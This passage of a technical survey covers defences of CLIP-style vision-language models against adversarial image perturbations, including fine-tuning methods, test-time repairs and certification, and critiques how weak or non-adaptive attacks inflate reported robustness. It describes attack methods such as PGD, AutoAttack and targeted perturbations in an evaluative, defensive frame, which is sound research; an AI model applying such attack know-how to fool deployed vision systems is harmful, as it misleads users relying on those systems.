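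Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that TRADES can also make a network look more robust than it is. They trained the same network repeatedly on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, changing only the random seed. One normal run scored 24.4% under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another scored higher under PGD, at 28.7%, but fell to 10.4% under AutoAttack. Most of the further drop came from Square Attack, a component of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. On its own it cut accuracy to 12.2%, while the strongest gradient-based component left it at 18.9%. Because Square Attack has less information than the gradient-based attacks, its greater success suggests that the gradients were misleading.

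By their criterion of a gap of at least eight points between PGD and Square Attack, this problem occurred in all ten runs with β = 1, seven of ten with β = 3, and none with β = 6. Weaker penalties, smaller batches and higher learning rates all made it more common.

Li and colleagues blame the way TRADES compares two outputs of the same model. The training attack pushes the outputs apart and the weight update pulls them together. Neither step uses a label, so the model can overfit to the particular perturbations the attack produces. In the affected runs, the model sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Ordinary adversarial training also relies on a short attack, but it trains the model to give the attacked image the correct label.

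### Sim-CLIP: the model's own clean view

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, apply a consistency penalty to CLIP's image encoder. They pass the clean image x and an attacked version z through the same encoder and train it to make the two embeddings point in the same direction:

L = −½ · [ cos( φ(z), stop(φ(x)) ) + cos( φ(x), stop(φ(z)) ) ]

The word "stop" marks a stop-gradient, which means training treats the marked embedding as a constant when computing the weight update. The first half of the loss moves the attacked embedding towards the clean one, and the second half moves the clean embedding towards the attacked one.

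This loss has no term for correct answers, and an encoder that maps every image to one point would minimise it. The published formula doesn't support Hossain and Imteaj's explanation that the stop-gradient prevents this collapse by making each view in turn a fixed target. The first half of the loss supplies the part of the gradient that passes through φ(z), and the second half supplies the part that passes through φ(x). Together they equal exactly half the gradient of −cos(φ(z), φ(x)) without a stop-gradient, so the update points in the same direction as it would without one. Other methods that compare two views and rely on a stop-gradient usually break this equality by adding a small extra network to one side, but Sim-CLIP's formula has no such network.

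Sim-CLIP more likely avoids collapse because it starts from a good encoder and changes it little. Training lasts two epochs on ImageNet at a low learning rate. The attack may also help, because its formula uses the image's true label to craft z, even though the method is described as unsupervised. Training without the stop-gradient would show whether it is needed to prevent collapse, but Hossain and Imteaj report no such experiment.

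Unlike FARE's fixed anchor, Sim-CLIP's anchor lets the encoder move away from the original CLIP as long as its embeddings of the clean and attacked images move together. This gives the encoder more freedom to become robust, but nothing in the loss keeps its embeddings usable by a LLaVA already trained on the original CLIP. They stayed usable in the reported tests, which used encoders trained at 4/255. LLaVA's caption score on clean COCO images was 122.3 with Sim-CLIP and 119.4 with FARE. Under attack at 4/255, it was 90.3 with Sim-CLIP and 83.5 with FARE.

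The attack in these tests was probably weak. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 40.9 for LLaVA with FARE at the same training and attack budgets, less than half the score in these tests. Even the undefended model scored 13.5 here, compared with 3.1 in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests. Hossain and Imteaj do not give the attack's settings, so Sim-CLIP's lead of about seven points may not hold under the stronger attack that Schlarmann and colleagues used. In targeted attacks at 4/255, none of 100 attempts succeeded against either encoder, though captions scored higher with Sim-CLIP, at 84.7 against 75.3.

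### PMG-AFT and AGFT: the original model's predictions

Anchoring to the original CLIP's class probabilities rules out both collapse and unlimited drift, but the embedding can still change in ways that don't affect the comparison with the training texts. PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning) adds this kind of anchoring to TeCoA's loss, along with supervision from clean images. TGA-ZSR anchors attention maps instead of probabilities. It also needs class labels, because a model can attend to the right part of an image and still misclassify it.

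AGFT (alignment-guided fine-tuning) drops the labels. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, train the model to give an attacked image the probabilities that the original CLIP gives the clean one:

L = − Σₖ qₖ(x) · log pₖ(z)

Here q comes from the original model and p from the model in training. The label for a picture of a cat gives only the class "cat", while q also shows that the original model assigns a higher probability to "dog" than to "lorry".

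AGFT first softens q by raising its temperature, which spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The original CLIP multiplies each cosine similarity by 100 before converting it to probabilities. AGFT instead multiplies by 72 for the anchor and 180 for the model being trained. In the cat example, the original lead of 0.024 becomes a target probability of 85% for "cat" instead of 92%. The trained model matches that target when its lead is 0.024 × 72/180 = 0.0096. AGFT therefore preserves the ranking of the classes but shrinks the gaps between their similarities to 40% of their original size. The measured gap between the best-matching text and the average text shrank by a similar factor, from 0.075 in the original CLIP to 0.029 after AGFT.

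Cui and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 1/255 and averaged accuracy over 15 datasets, including ImageNet. GLADIATOR, another fine-tuning method in the comparison, adds noise to the features and limits how steeply the loss can change.

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.9 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| TGA-ZSR | 55.1 | 40.8 | 39.9 |
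| PMG-AFT | 59.2 | 41.7 | 40.1 |
| GLADIATOR | 60.3 | 43.5 | 41.9 |
| AGFT | 61.4 | 46.6 | 42.8 |

AGFT leads in every column, but its margin over GLADIATOR shrinks from 3.1 points under PGD to 0.9 under AutoAttack. A plausible cause is AGFT's softened predictions, which had an average confidence of 24% on clean images, compared with 54% for TeCoA. When a model spreads its probability over many classes, the usual PGD loss pushes the image towards all of them at once instead of towards the closest wrong answer. AutoAttack includes a loss that concentrates on the leading classes and ignores the overall scale of the scores. Part of AGFT's apparent robustness under PGD therefore seems to come from PGD being less effective against softened predictions, although most of AGFT's gain over TeCoA remains under AutoAttack.

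Most of the benefit comes from the anchor. With no softening and CLIP's usual temperature, AGFT still reached 61.0% accuracy on clean images and 45.1% under PGD. AGFT also adds little training time, because it needs only one extra pass through the original model. An epoch took 26 minutes, compared with 23 for TeCoA and 34 for PMG-AFT.

The anchor also passes on the original model's mistakes. If CLIP mistakes a wolf for a husky, AGFT trains the new model to make the same mistake under attack. On ImageNet, AGFT's clean accuracy was 60.1%, almost the same as the original CLIP's 59.5%, while TGA-ZSR, which learned from the labels, reached 71.0%. As with FARE, clean accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite photographs fell sharply, from 45.4% to 25.1%.

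### CAW: more weight on uncertain images

CAW (confidence-aware weighting) combines labels with two anchors. Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Zero-Shot Robustness of Vision Language Models Via Confidence-Aware Weighting*, use the loss

L = L(TeCoA) + 6 · (1 − p_y(z)) · KL( p(z) ‖ q(x) ) + 3 · ‖φ(z) − φ₀(z)‖

The second term again penalizes differences between the prediction on the attacked image and the original model's prediction on the clean image. Its weight increases as the attack lowers the probability of the correct class. The weight factor is 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 0.8 if it is 0.2. Training therefore focuses on the images for which the attack is most effective.

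The third term resembles FARE's loss, but its target is the original encoder's output for the attacked image instead of the clean image. The original encoder has no defence, so the attack may corrupt this target too. When training begins, the two encoders are identical, so this term is zero even if both outputs are completely wrong. The term limits how far the trained encoder can drift from the original, but the robustness has to come from the other two terms.

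Trained with ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, CAW averaged 33.5% under AutoAttack over 15 datasets, compared with 31.6% for both TGA-ZSR and PMG-AFT. Its clean accuracy was 53.8%, above PMG-AFT's 47.3% but below FARE's 60.4%, though FARE scored only 20.3% under AutoAttack. CAW's robustness advantage seems limited to small perturbations. Averaged over PGD attacks at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, CAW scored 19.5% and PMG-AFT 19.3%. Since CAW led by 1.7 points at 1/255, it must have been slightly behind on average at the two larger budgets.

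### Adversarial prompt tuning

All these methods update the image encoder's weights. Adversarial prompt tuning keeps the weights fixed and learns a few vectors that the model receives as extra input. In APT, the first text-based version, they replace the words "a photo of a":

t = [v₁] [v₂] … [vₘ] [class name]

Training attacks each image as usual, then adjusts the vectors v to lower the loss. The method works with as few as one labelled image per class, but it fits the model to a known list of classes.

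Learned text vectors can't make image embeddings any steadier. They can only move the class texts to places where the embeddings' movements do less harm. APT therefore starts from an encoder that TeCoA has already made more robust. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*, start from the same kind of encoder but add learned vectors to the first nine layers of both encoders. Their method, CAPT, uses the loss

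L = −log p_y(x) + 100 · [ (1 − a) · KL( p(z), p(x) ) + a · KL( p(z), q(x) ) ]

This is TRADES with two anchors, the tuned model's clean prediction p(x) and the frozen model's clean prediction q(x). The weight a is supposed to favour the more reliable anchor, but the printed formula does the opposite, possibly because of a misprint. It simplifies to a = p_y(x) / (p_y(x) + q_y(x)), so if the tuned model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the frozen model gives it 0.3, the frozen model's anchor receives 75% of the weight.

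Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss separately on photographs of car models, with 16 training images per class. They do not state the perturbation budget for this test.

| Training loss | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on attacked images, as in APT | 44.4 | 36.7 |
| Labels on clean images only | 75.0 | 8.5 |
| Clean labels and own-prediction anchor | 73.9 | 33.2 |
| Clean labels and frozen-model anchor | 75.7 | 29.4 |
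| Clean labels and both anchors | 76.1 | 35.7 |

A consistency penalty restores most of the robustness lost when training on clean labels alone, whether its target is the model's own predictions or the frozen model's. The model's own predictions work better under attack, probably because they adapt to the new task, while the frozen model's predictions preserve slightly more clean accuracy.

With 16 images per ImageNet class and a budget of 4/255, CAPT reached 61.0% accuracy on clean images and 21.7% under attack, compared with 40.8% and 12.2% for the better of two APT versions. At 1/255, CAPT was still more accurate than APT on clean images (64.3% vs. 58.0%) but less accurate under attack (38.9% vs. 40.8%). With one training image per class, CAPT's robust accuracy at 1/255 was 29.9%, below the 38.5% of a hand-written prompt.

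Yang and colleagues tested CAPT only with 100-step PGD. Its loss closely resembles that of TRADES. The worst TRADES runs looked strong under PGD but lost more than half their accuracy under AutoAttack. CAPT's large lead at 4/255 therefore needs to be tested with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients.

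## Consistency checks and repairs when the model is used

Unlike a consistency penalty, which changes the model's weights, a test-time defence leaves them unchanged and works on each image as it arrives. Both methods compare versions of an image, but the test-time defence treats disagreement between them as a sign of an attack, and sometimes as a clue to what the original image showed.

An attack such as PGD tunes many tiny pixel changes to work together on one exact picture. Flipping, cropping, blurring or adding noise disturbs this arrangement, while a cat in the picture usually stays recognisable. A defence can exploit the difference in three steps:

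1. Measure how the image's embedding reacts to an alteration.
2. Decide from that measurement whether to intervene. The rule for this decision is known as a gate.
3. Repair the image, its embedding or the text prompts.

Papers often present all three as a single method, but each can fail on its own. A gate that intervenes too readily damages clean images, and a repair can change the prediction for a correctly detected image from one wrong class to another.

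### How attacked images react to noise

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured how far random noise n moves an embedding, relative to the embedding's length:

r = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

Here x is the image the defender receives, clean or attacked. When the noise changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 or 4/255, attacked images moved less than clean ones, an effect that Xing and colleagues call "false stability".

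The proposed explanation for false stability is that an attack follows the direction in which the encoder is most sensitive, and random noise has almost no component in that direction. But this is just as true of noise added to a clean image, so it doesn't explain the difference between attacked and clean images, and false stability is better treated as an experimental finding.

It also holds only for weak noise. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that the order reverses under strong noise. Attacked images then move much further than clean ones, and the two groups are easier to tell apart. The same reversal occurred with other kinds of noise and with changes to colour and geometry. They suggest that an attack moves the embedding into a small, isolated region, and that strong noise, unlike weak noise, pushes it back out towards the embeddings of clean images.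 The difference largely disappears in adversarially trained models, so a detector based on it is of little use with them.

### Test-Time Counterattack

Xing and colleagues' defence, Test-Time Counterattack (TTC), uses PGD to push a suspicious image's embedding away from where the attacker left it:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to each pixel value and compute r.
2. If r is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise still in place.
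3. Otherwise, start from that noise and take two PGD steps to find a change δ, again of at most 4/255, that maximises ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖.
4. Average the starting noise and the results of the two steps, with weights proportional to 1, e² and e⁴. The last step gets about 87% of the weight.
5. Add this average to the image and classify it.

The counterattack uses no label and has no target. In the earlier cat example, the embeddings lie on a circle, with "cat" at 0°, "dog" at 37° and the boundary between them at 18°. The attack moved the photograph from 16° to 21°. Moving it another 10° could restore "cat" by taking it back to 11°, or make "dog" more certain by taking it on to 31°. Both moves increase the distance that TTC maximises, so the method works only to the extent that leaving the attacker's region tends to lead back to the right class.

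The gate's threshold determines how many clean images TTC disturbs. The table gives averages over 16 datasets for CLIP ViT-B/32, with ten steps of PGD at 1/255.

| Threshold for r | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.10 | 61.5 | 18.1 |
| 0.20 | 59.8 | 39.2 |
| 0.30 | 54.2 | 43.9 |
| 0.40 | 47.8 | 44.5 |

At 0.20, clean accuracy falls by less than two points on average, but by ten on ImageNet, from 59.7% to 49.4%. Stronger attacks need longer counterattacks. For attacks at 4/255, Xing and colleagues increased the number of steps from two to five, which gave an average robust accuracy of 20.6% but reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to 34.0%. Because a defender rarely knows an attack's strength in advance, Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps.

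TTC can also run on a fine-tuned encoder. It raised FARE's robust accuracy from 20.0% to 33.9%, but TeCoA's only from 26.5% to 29.1%. Both are below the 39.2% TTC reached with the original CLIP. Xing and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to fine-tuning, which makes the encoder less sensitive to pixel changes, including the counterattack's.

### Self-Calibrated Consistency

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, give the counterattack a target. Their method, SCC, guesses the class from several views of the image and uses the guess to guide the repair:

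1. Run five steps of TTC's counterattack as a warm-up.
2. Make two noisy views of the resulting image, one of them mirrored, and average their class probabilities to get p̄.
3. Sharpen the average by squaring each probability and rescaling, so that qₖ = p̄ₖ² / Σⱼ p̄ⱼ². These probabilities are the soft pseudo-label. Call the most probable class ŷ.
4. Combine the class texts into an anchor, s = Σₖ qₖ ψ(tₖ).
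5. Return to the received image and find one correction δ, of at most 4/255, that maximises 4 · M(δ) + ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖².
6. Add δ to the image, make two views of the result, average their class scores and choose the highest.

The second term in step 5 is TTC's push away from the received embedding. The first is a margin:

M(δ) = cos(φ(x + δ), s) − max over k ≠ ŷ of cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(tₖ))

It rewards similarity to the anchor and penalises similarity to the strongest competing class.

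If the two views of the cat photograph give "cat" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.75, the average is 0.60, which sharpening raises to 0.69. The anchor is 0.69 · (1, 0) + 0.31 · (0.8, 0.6), or about (0.94, 0.19), which lies at 11° on the circle. The attacked embedding, at 21°, has a margin of 0.986 − 0.960 = 0.026. Moving it to 11° raises the margin to 0.103, and moving it to 31° lowers it to −0.051. SCC therefore favors the direction that restores "cat".

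If the views had favoured "dog", the same procedure would have pushed the image towards "dog". Liu and colleagues prove that a small enough correction step increases the margin of the guessed class, but that class may be wrong. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), who presented SCC at the International Conference on Machine Learning under the same title, reported how close the anchor comes to the correct class's text. On attacked ImageNet images, the average cosine similarity was 0.860, compared with 0.826 when they used only the single most probable class and 0.926 when they built the anchor from clean images.

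Most of SCC's improvement over TTC comes from averaging views. Without the anchor or the averaging, robust accuracy was 39.2%. The anchor alone raised it to 39.8%, averaging alone to 48.0%, and both together to 51.7%. Liu and colleagues argue that averaging L views divides the variance of the predictions by L, but this holds only if the views' errors are independent. Two views of the same attacked picture share much of their error. If the correlation between them is 0.8, averaging them reduces the variance by only 10%, compared with 50% for independent errors.

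Averaging views also works without a counterattack. Xing and colleagues evaluated test-time transformation ensembling (TTE), which averages predictions over nine flipped and cropped views. It reached 33.3% robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy, though robust accuracy varied by about four points between runs. Liu and colleagues leave TTE out of their main comparison.

### How SCC compares with fine-tuning

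The next table combines SCC's main results with the figure for TTE. All the methods use ViT-B/32, and the attack is again ten steps of PGD at 1/255 on 16 datasets.

| Method | Type of defence | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 61.5 | 2.7 |
| TeCoA | fine-tuning | 40.3 | 26.5 |
| PMG-AFT | fine-tuning | 42.3 | 28.8 |
| FARE | fine-tuning | 51.0 | 20.0 |
| TTE | test-time | 61.8 | 33.3 |
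| TTC | test-time | 59.8 | 39.2 |
| SCC | test-time | 60.2 | 51.7 |

SCC appears to offer nearly twice TeCoA's robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the attacker knew less about SCC than about TeCoA. Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the model's weights and gradients but no access to the test-time operations. In the tests of SCC and TTC, the attacker therefore targeted plain CLIP, without knowing about the defence added afterwards. TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE are fine-tuned models whose defence lies entirely in their weights, so the attacker had full knowledge of them. Liu and colleagues mention adaptive attacks in their set-up, but the two they name, PGD and CW, are standard gradient attacks that do not take SCC's repair into account.

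The fine-tuned models were also weakly trained, on Tiny-ImageNet with attacks of only two steps at 1/255. Cui and colleagues' AGFT, which trained the same ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 1/255, reached 46.6% under PGD, with clean accuracy similar to SCC's. The two evaluations use slightly different sets of 15 datasets, but the comparison suggests that good fine-tuning, tested against a better-informed attacker, comes within a few points of SCC.

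SCC's result on PCAM, the microscope images with two possible answers, shows why the knowledge gap matters. SCC classified 54.4% of clean images correctly and 70.0% of attacked ones. An attacker who targeted the whole system could have held accuracy to 54.4% by leaving the images unchanged. The attack on plain CLIP must therefore have made the repaired images easier to classify.

SCC holds up better than TTC against stronger standard attacks. In the conference presentation, SCC scored 47.9% under 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, compared with 28.5% for TTC. Under AutoAttack, at an unstated budget, SCC scored 36.8% and TTC 7.4%. SCC also worked with BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. On six medical datasets, it raised average robust accuracy from near zero to 34.0%, compared with 10.6% for TTC, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

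### Tuning the prompt for each image

*R-TPT* (robust test-time prompt tuning; Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image. It starts with 64 randomly altered views of the image and keeps those on which the model is most confident. It then takes one training step on the prompt that replaces "a photo of a", and discards the change before the next image.

Earlier prompt tuning minimised the entropy of the views' average prediction p̄. Entropy, written H, is low when one class has most of the probability. Sheng and colleagues split this quantity into two parts:

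H(p̄) = average over views v of [ H(pᵥ) + KL(pᵥ ‖ p̄) ]

The KL term is a consistency penalty that pulls every view's prediction towards the average. This does little harm with a clean image, but with an attacked one the average includes a confident wrong prediction, so the penalty can spread the error to other views. R-TPT therefore drops this term and only makes each view's own prediction more confident.

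R-TPT's final answer is a weighted average over the views, with more weight given to views whose embeddings are close to those of their nearest neighbours. The attacked original usually lies apart from the rest and gets a weight near zero. R-TPT has no gate, so it applies the whole procedure to every image.

Under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, R-TPT with ViT-B/16 averaged 41.2% robust accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 33.7% for a plain average of the views. Its clean accuracy was 61.1%, almost the same as CLIP's. One of the eight, a dataset of aircraft models, should not count because every method has identical clean and robust accuracy on it. Sheng and colleagues computed their attacks on CLIP before any tuning.

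In an experiment with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, most of the robustness came from averaging the views. Averaging gave 41.3%, weighting the views raised this to 44.3%, and adding prompt tuning raised it to 45.8%. Prompt tuning alone gave only 3.6%.

### Moving the embedding back

ATAC (augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction), by Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, corrects the embedding directly. It makes five views of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15° or 30° in either direction, and computes how each view's embedding differs from the original's:

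dᵢ = φ(viewᵢ) − φ(x)

With clean images, these differences point in scattered directions. With attacked images, they tend to point the same way, because every view weakens the same attack. ATAC measures the average cosine similarity between the differences and their mean d̄. If it exceeds 0.85, the corrected embedding is φ(x) + 7 · d̄. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would move the embedding away from the views and is presumably a misprint.)

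The factor of 7 moves the embedding far beyond the views. Suppose the attacked cat photograph is at (0.936, 0.352) and the average of its views is at (0.944, 0.330). The correction gives (0.992, 0.198), whose similarity to "cat" is 0.981, higher than the clean photograph's 0.960.

ATAC was also more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Across 13 datasets, it averaged 80.9% on images attacked with ten steps of PGD at 4/255 and 60.2% on clean images. On a dataset where the model must name the country in which a photograph was taken, it was right on 65.6% of attacked images and 16.5% of clean ones. Su and Balogh explain that an untargeted attack uses the correct label to decide which way to push the embedding. The attack therefore leaves a trace that points away from the right answer, and ATAC moves the embedding in the opposite direction.

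They tested this explanation on six datasets with attacks that leave less of a trace:

| Attack on plain CLIP at 4/255 | Accuracy with ATAC (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 81.4 |
| PGD that stops at the first wrong answer | 54.1 |
| PGD that maximises the change in embedding, without a label | 37.5 |
| PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class | 35.4 |

More than half of ATAC's accuracy under ordinary PGD therefore depends on the attacker's choice of objective. None of these attacks was designed to account for ATAC, and attacks designed to do so lower its accuracy much further.

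### Filtering out fine detail

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR), by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes. They found that filtering changes the embeddings of attacked images much more than those of clean images or images with ordinary random noise. Attacks depend on fine detail because CLIP is especially sensitive to it. An attack restricted to broad patterns needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a fine-grained one at 2/255, and left visible waves in the picture.

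CSR's gate compares the embeddings of the image x and its filtered version x̃. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, the image passes unchanged. Otherwise, CSR takes three PGD steps to find a correction of at most 4/255 that maximises

cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x̃)) − cos(φ(x + δ), φ(x))

The first term attracts the image towards its filtered version, and the second repels it from the attacked embedding, as TTC does. On general object datasets, repulsion alone gave 44.7% robust accuracy, attraction alone 51.6%, and both together 69.8%. As with SCC, the counterattack works much better when it has a target to move towards. Classifying the filtered image directly is less effective, because the filter also removes details that CLIP uses.

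CSR averaged 58.1% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, using ViT-B/16 against ten steps of PGD at 1/255. R-TPT averaged 51.2% and TTC 24.5%. CSR lost only 0.7 points of clean accuracy. It may also benefit from the trace that ATAC exploits. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR's accuracy was 60.3% under ordinary PGD but 46.9% when the attack targeted a chosen class.

CSR's comparison with fine-tuning is hard to trust. FARE's accuracy on the general datasets fell only from 66.6% to 65.4% under a 50-step attack at 4/255. When Waseda and colleagues attacked a FARE encoder of the same size directly, it lost more than half its accuracy. Nie and colleagues probably crafted their adversarial images on the original CLIP and reused them on the fine-tuned models, which would explain the small drop.

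### A better gate for existing repairs

Malik and colleagues' drift gating decides whether to apply an existing defence by adding strong noise to a copy of the image and measuring how far the embedding moves. If it moves a long way, the method applies the defence. Otherwise, CLIP classifies the original image as usual. This reverses TTC's rule, which intervenes when weak noise moves the embedding too little.

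The gate was tested on eight datasets against 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, and the reported score is the mean of clean and robust accuracy. One of the repairs, AOM, moves an image's embedding towards the average embedding of several noisy copies of it.

| Repair | Without the new gate (%) | With the new gate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of up to 48/255 | 63.0 | 66.6 |
| TTC | 65.7 | 71.4 |
| AOM | 68.4 | 73.2 |
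| R-TPT | 68.8 | 73.2 |

Strong, unoptimised random noise came within three points of TTC, so much of a counterattack's benefit may come from disrupting the attack in any way. The mean gives clean and attacked images equal weight, but attacks are rare in most real uses, and a gate's main value is that it leaves clean images unchanged.

### Test-time defences for generative models

R-TPT and ATAC act on the comparison between an image embedding and a list of class texts, which a generative VLM such as LLaVA does not make. CSR repairs the image itself, so any model can use the result. Nie and colleagues tested CSR on LLaVA with attacks of up to 16/255 and scored the answers as a percentage of the undefended model's performance on clean images. The attack lowered the captioning score to 21.3%, and CSR raised it to 64.3%. For question answering, the score fell to 22.6%, and CSR raised it to 65.6%.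 With TTC, the scores were only 24.1% for captioning and 27.3% for question answering. Other defences add random noise to the image before the model processes it.

PDA, published in April 2026, paraphrases the user's question, splits it into simpler ones and aggregates the model's answers. For example, "Is it safe to cross?" might be paraphrased as "Can a pedestrian cross now?" and split into "Is there a traffic light?" and "What colour is it?" An attacker who tuned the image to one wording may not have changed the model's answers to the other questions.

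The benefit depends on how independent the answers' errors are. If three answers each have a 70% chance of being right and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. But all the answers rely on the same image features. If the attack has made the image encoder represent a red light as green, the model may give the same wrong answer however the user words the question.

### Running costs

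Test-time defences need extra compute for every image, whereas fine-tuning needs it only once. The table shows the time per image, in milliseconds, from three studies. The studies used different hardware and settings, so only times within the same column are comparable.

| Method | Nie and colleagues | Su and Balogh | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 3.4 | 3.6 | – |
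| TTE | 5.4 | – | – |
| CSR, clean image | 4.2 | – | – |
| CSR, attacked image | 26.2 | – | – |
| ATAC | – | 18.4 | – |
| TTC | 33–35 | 20.7 | 12.0 |
| SCC | – | – | 12.5 |
| R-TPT, 64 views | 176 | 916 | 370 |

R-TPT is by far the slowest, taking about 50 to 250 times as long as plain CLIP. Using fewer views would make it faster with little loss of robust accuracy. On a dataset of human actions, Sheng and colleagues reduced the number of views from 64 to 16, which cut the time per image from 0.58 to 0.20 seconds and lowered robust accuracy from 41.0% to 40.0%.

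SCC's reported time is only half a millisecond longer than TTC's, which seems too little for the extra work. SCC takes five warm-up steps and two correction steps, each of which needs a gradient, while TTC takes two steps.

CSR benefits most from its gate, because a clean image needs only a filter and a second pass through the encoder. If one image in a hundred is attacked, CSR takes an average of about 4.4 milliseconds per image, 30% more than plain CLIP.

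ATAC needs no gradients, only five extra forward passes through the encoder per image. FARE's fine-tuning processes 28 million images by the earlier estimate. If a training step takes three times as much compute as a forward pass, that is equivalent to roughly 84 million forward passes, so ATAC uses more compute than FARE's fine-tuning after about 17 million images.

In a generative VLM, the language model usually uses most of the compute. An image repair such as CSR runs once, before the model generates any text, whereas PDA must generate a separate answer to every version of the question. The model can encode the image once and reuse the result, but the compute needed to generate the answers still grows with the number of versions.

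## What a robust accuracy figure measures

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under every change within the perturbation budget. Researchers can't check every change, so they run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. The attack may fail on an image because no change within the budget would fool the model, or because it missed one that would. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and adding a better attack can lower it but not raise it.

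A certificate proves that no permitted change to a particular image alters the model's prediction, so the share of images with correct, certified predictions is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a model still answers correctly on 400 of 1,000 images after an attack, and 150 of those have certificates. Its true robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is then between 15% and 40%, and only a stronger attack or a better proof can narrow the range.

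Even without a certificate, some results suggest that an attack was weak. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images. Yet Nie and colleagues report that a TeCoA encoder scored 17.2% on clean pictures of scenes and 17.8% under attack. Accuracy also can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. In a test by Malik and colleagues, the undefended LLaVA correctly answered 6.2% of questions about text in images under an attack at 4/255 and 6.5% under one at 8/255. A stronger attack at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero.

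### Randomised smoothing

The most scalable way to obtain certificates is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the majority class. A small change to the image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and a majority class that wins a share p of the votes, no perturbation shorter than R can change the answer:

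R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9 give R = 0.32. The true p is unknown, so the method estimates it cautiously from a sample, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The sample is normally 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of each image, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

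R is a Euclidean length, whereas the budgets in this research limit each pixel value separately. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture by 4/255 produces a perturbation of length √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1, which is 19 times the radius in the example. Even if all 100,000 copies voted alike, the 99.9% confidence limit would cap R at about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 1.6 to certify that length, more than the whole range from black to white. A budget of 1/255 would still need σ = 0.4, enough noise to hide much of the picture. Standard Gaussian smoothing is therefore of little use for certifying the budgets against which researchers test these models.

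The certificate also applies only to the whole voting system, so it does not guarantee how CLIP behaves when it classifies the image once, without the noise.

### Certificates for CLIP's embeddings and for text

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Let S be ½ · (1 + c), where c is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the noisy copies and that of the clean image. If an attacked image z differs from x by a length of at most d, the averaged embedding φ̂ satisfies

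cos( φ̂(z), φ(x) ) ≥ 2 · Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − d/σ ) − 1

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) exceeds d/σ. Xia and colleagues applied the method to CLIP and two similar encoders, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. To raise S, they train a module that removes noise before the encoder and another that corrects the embedding after it, and leave the encoder's own weights alone.

With c = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the guaranteed similarity stays above 0.5 for perturbations up to a length of 0.24. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the picture, changes each pixel value by about a sixth of one brightness level. A similarity of 0.5 is also a loose guarantee. In the earlier cat example, the prediction flipped even though the attacked embedding had a similarity of 0.997 to the clean one. Xia and colleagues show how to turn the bound into a certified prediction for classification and image-text retrieval. In a generative VLM, the bound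 covers only the features that the language model receives, so the reply could still change.

Certifying the reply itself is harder because voting needs a limited set of answers. If every distinct sentence counts as a class, there may be no majority. Seferis and colleagues therefore have a second model group the replies, for example by meaning or by whether they are harmful, and count the votes for each group. They also argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples would suffice with little loss.

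The proof assumes that the sorting model makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose instead that it labels 20% of harmful replies as harmless but never labels a harmless reply as harmful. A VLM that writes harmless replies for only 40% of the noisy copies would then appear to write them for 52%, and the system could wrongly certify it as harmless. Even a correct certificate would not guarantee that the VLM describes the picture accurately.

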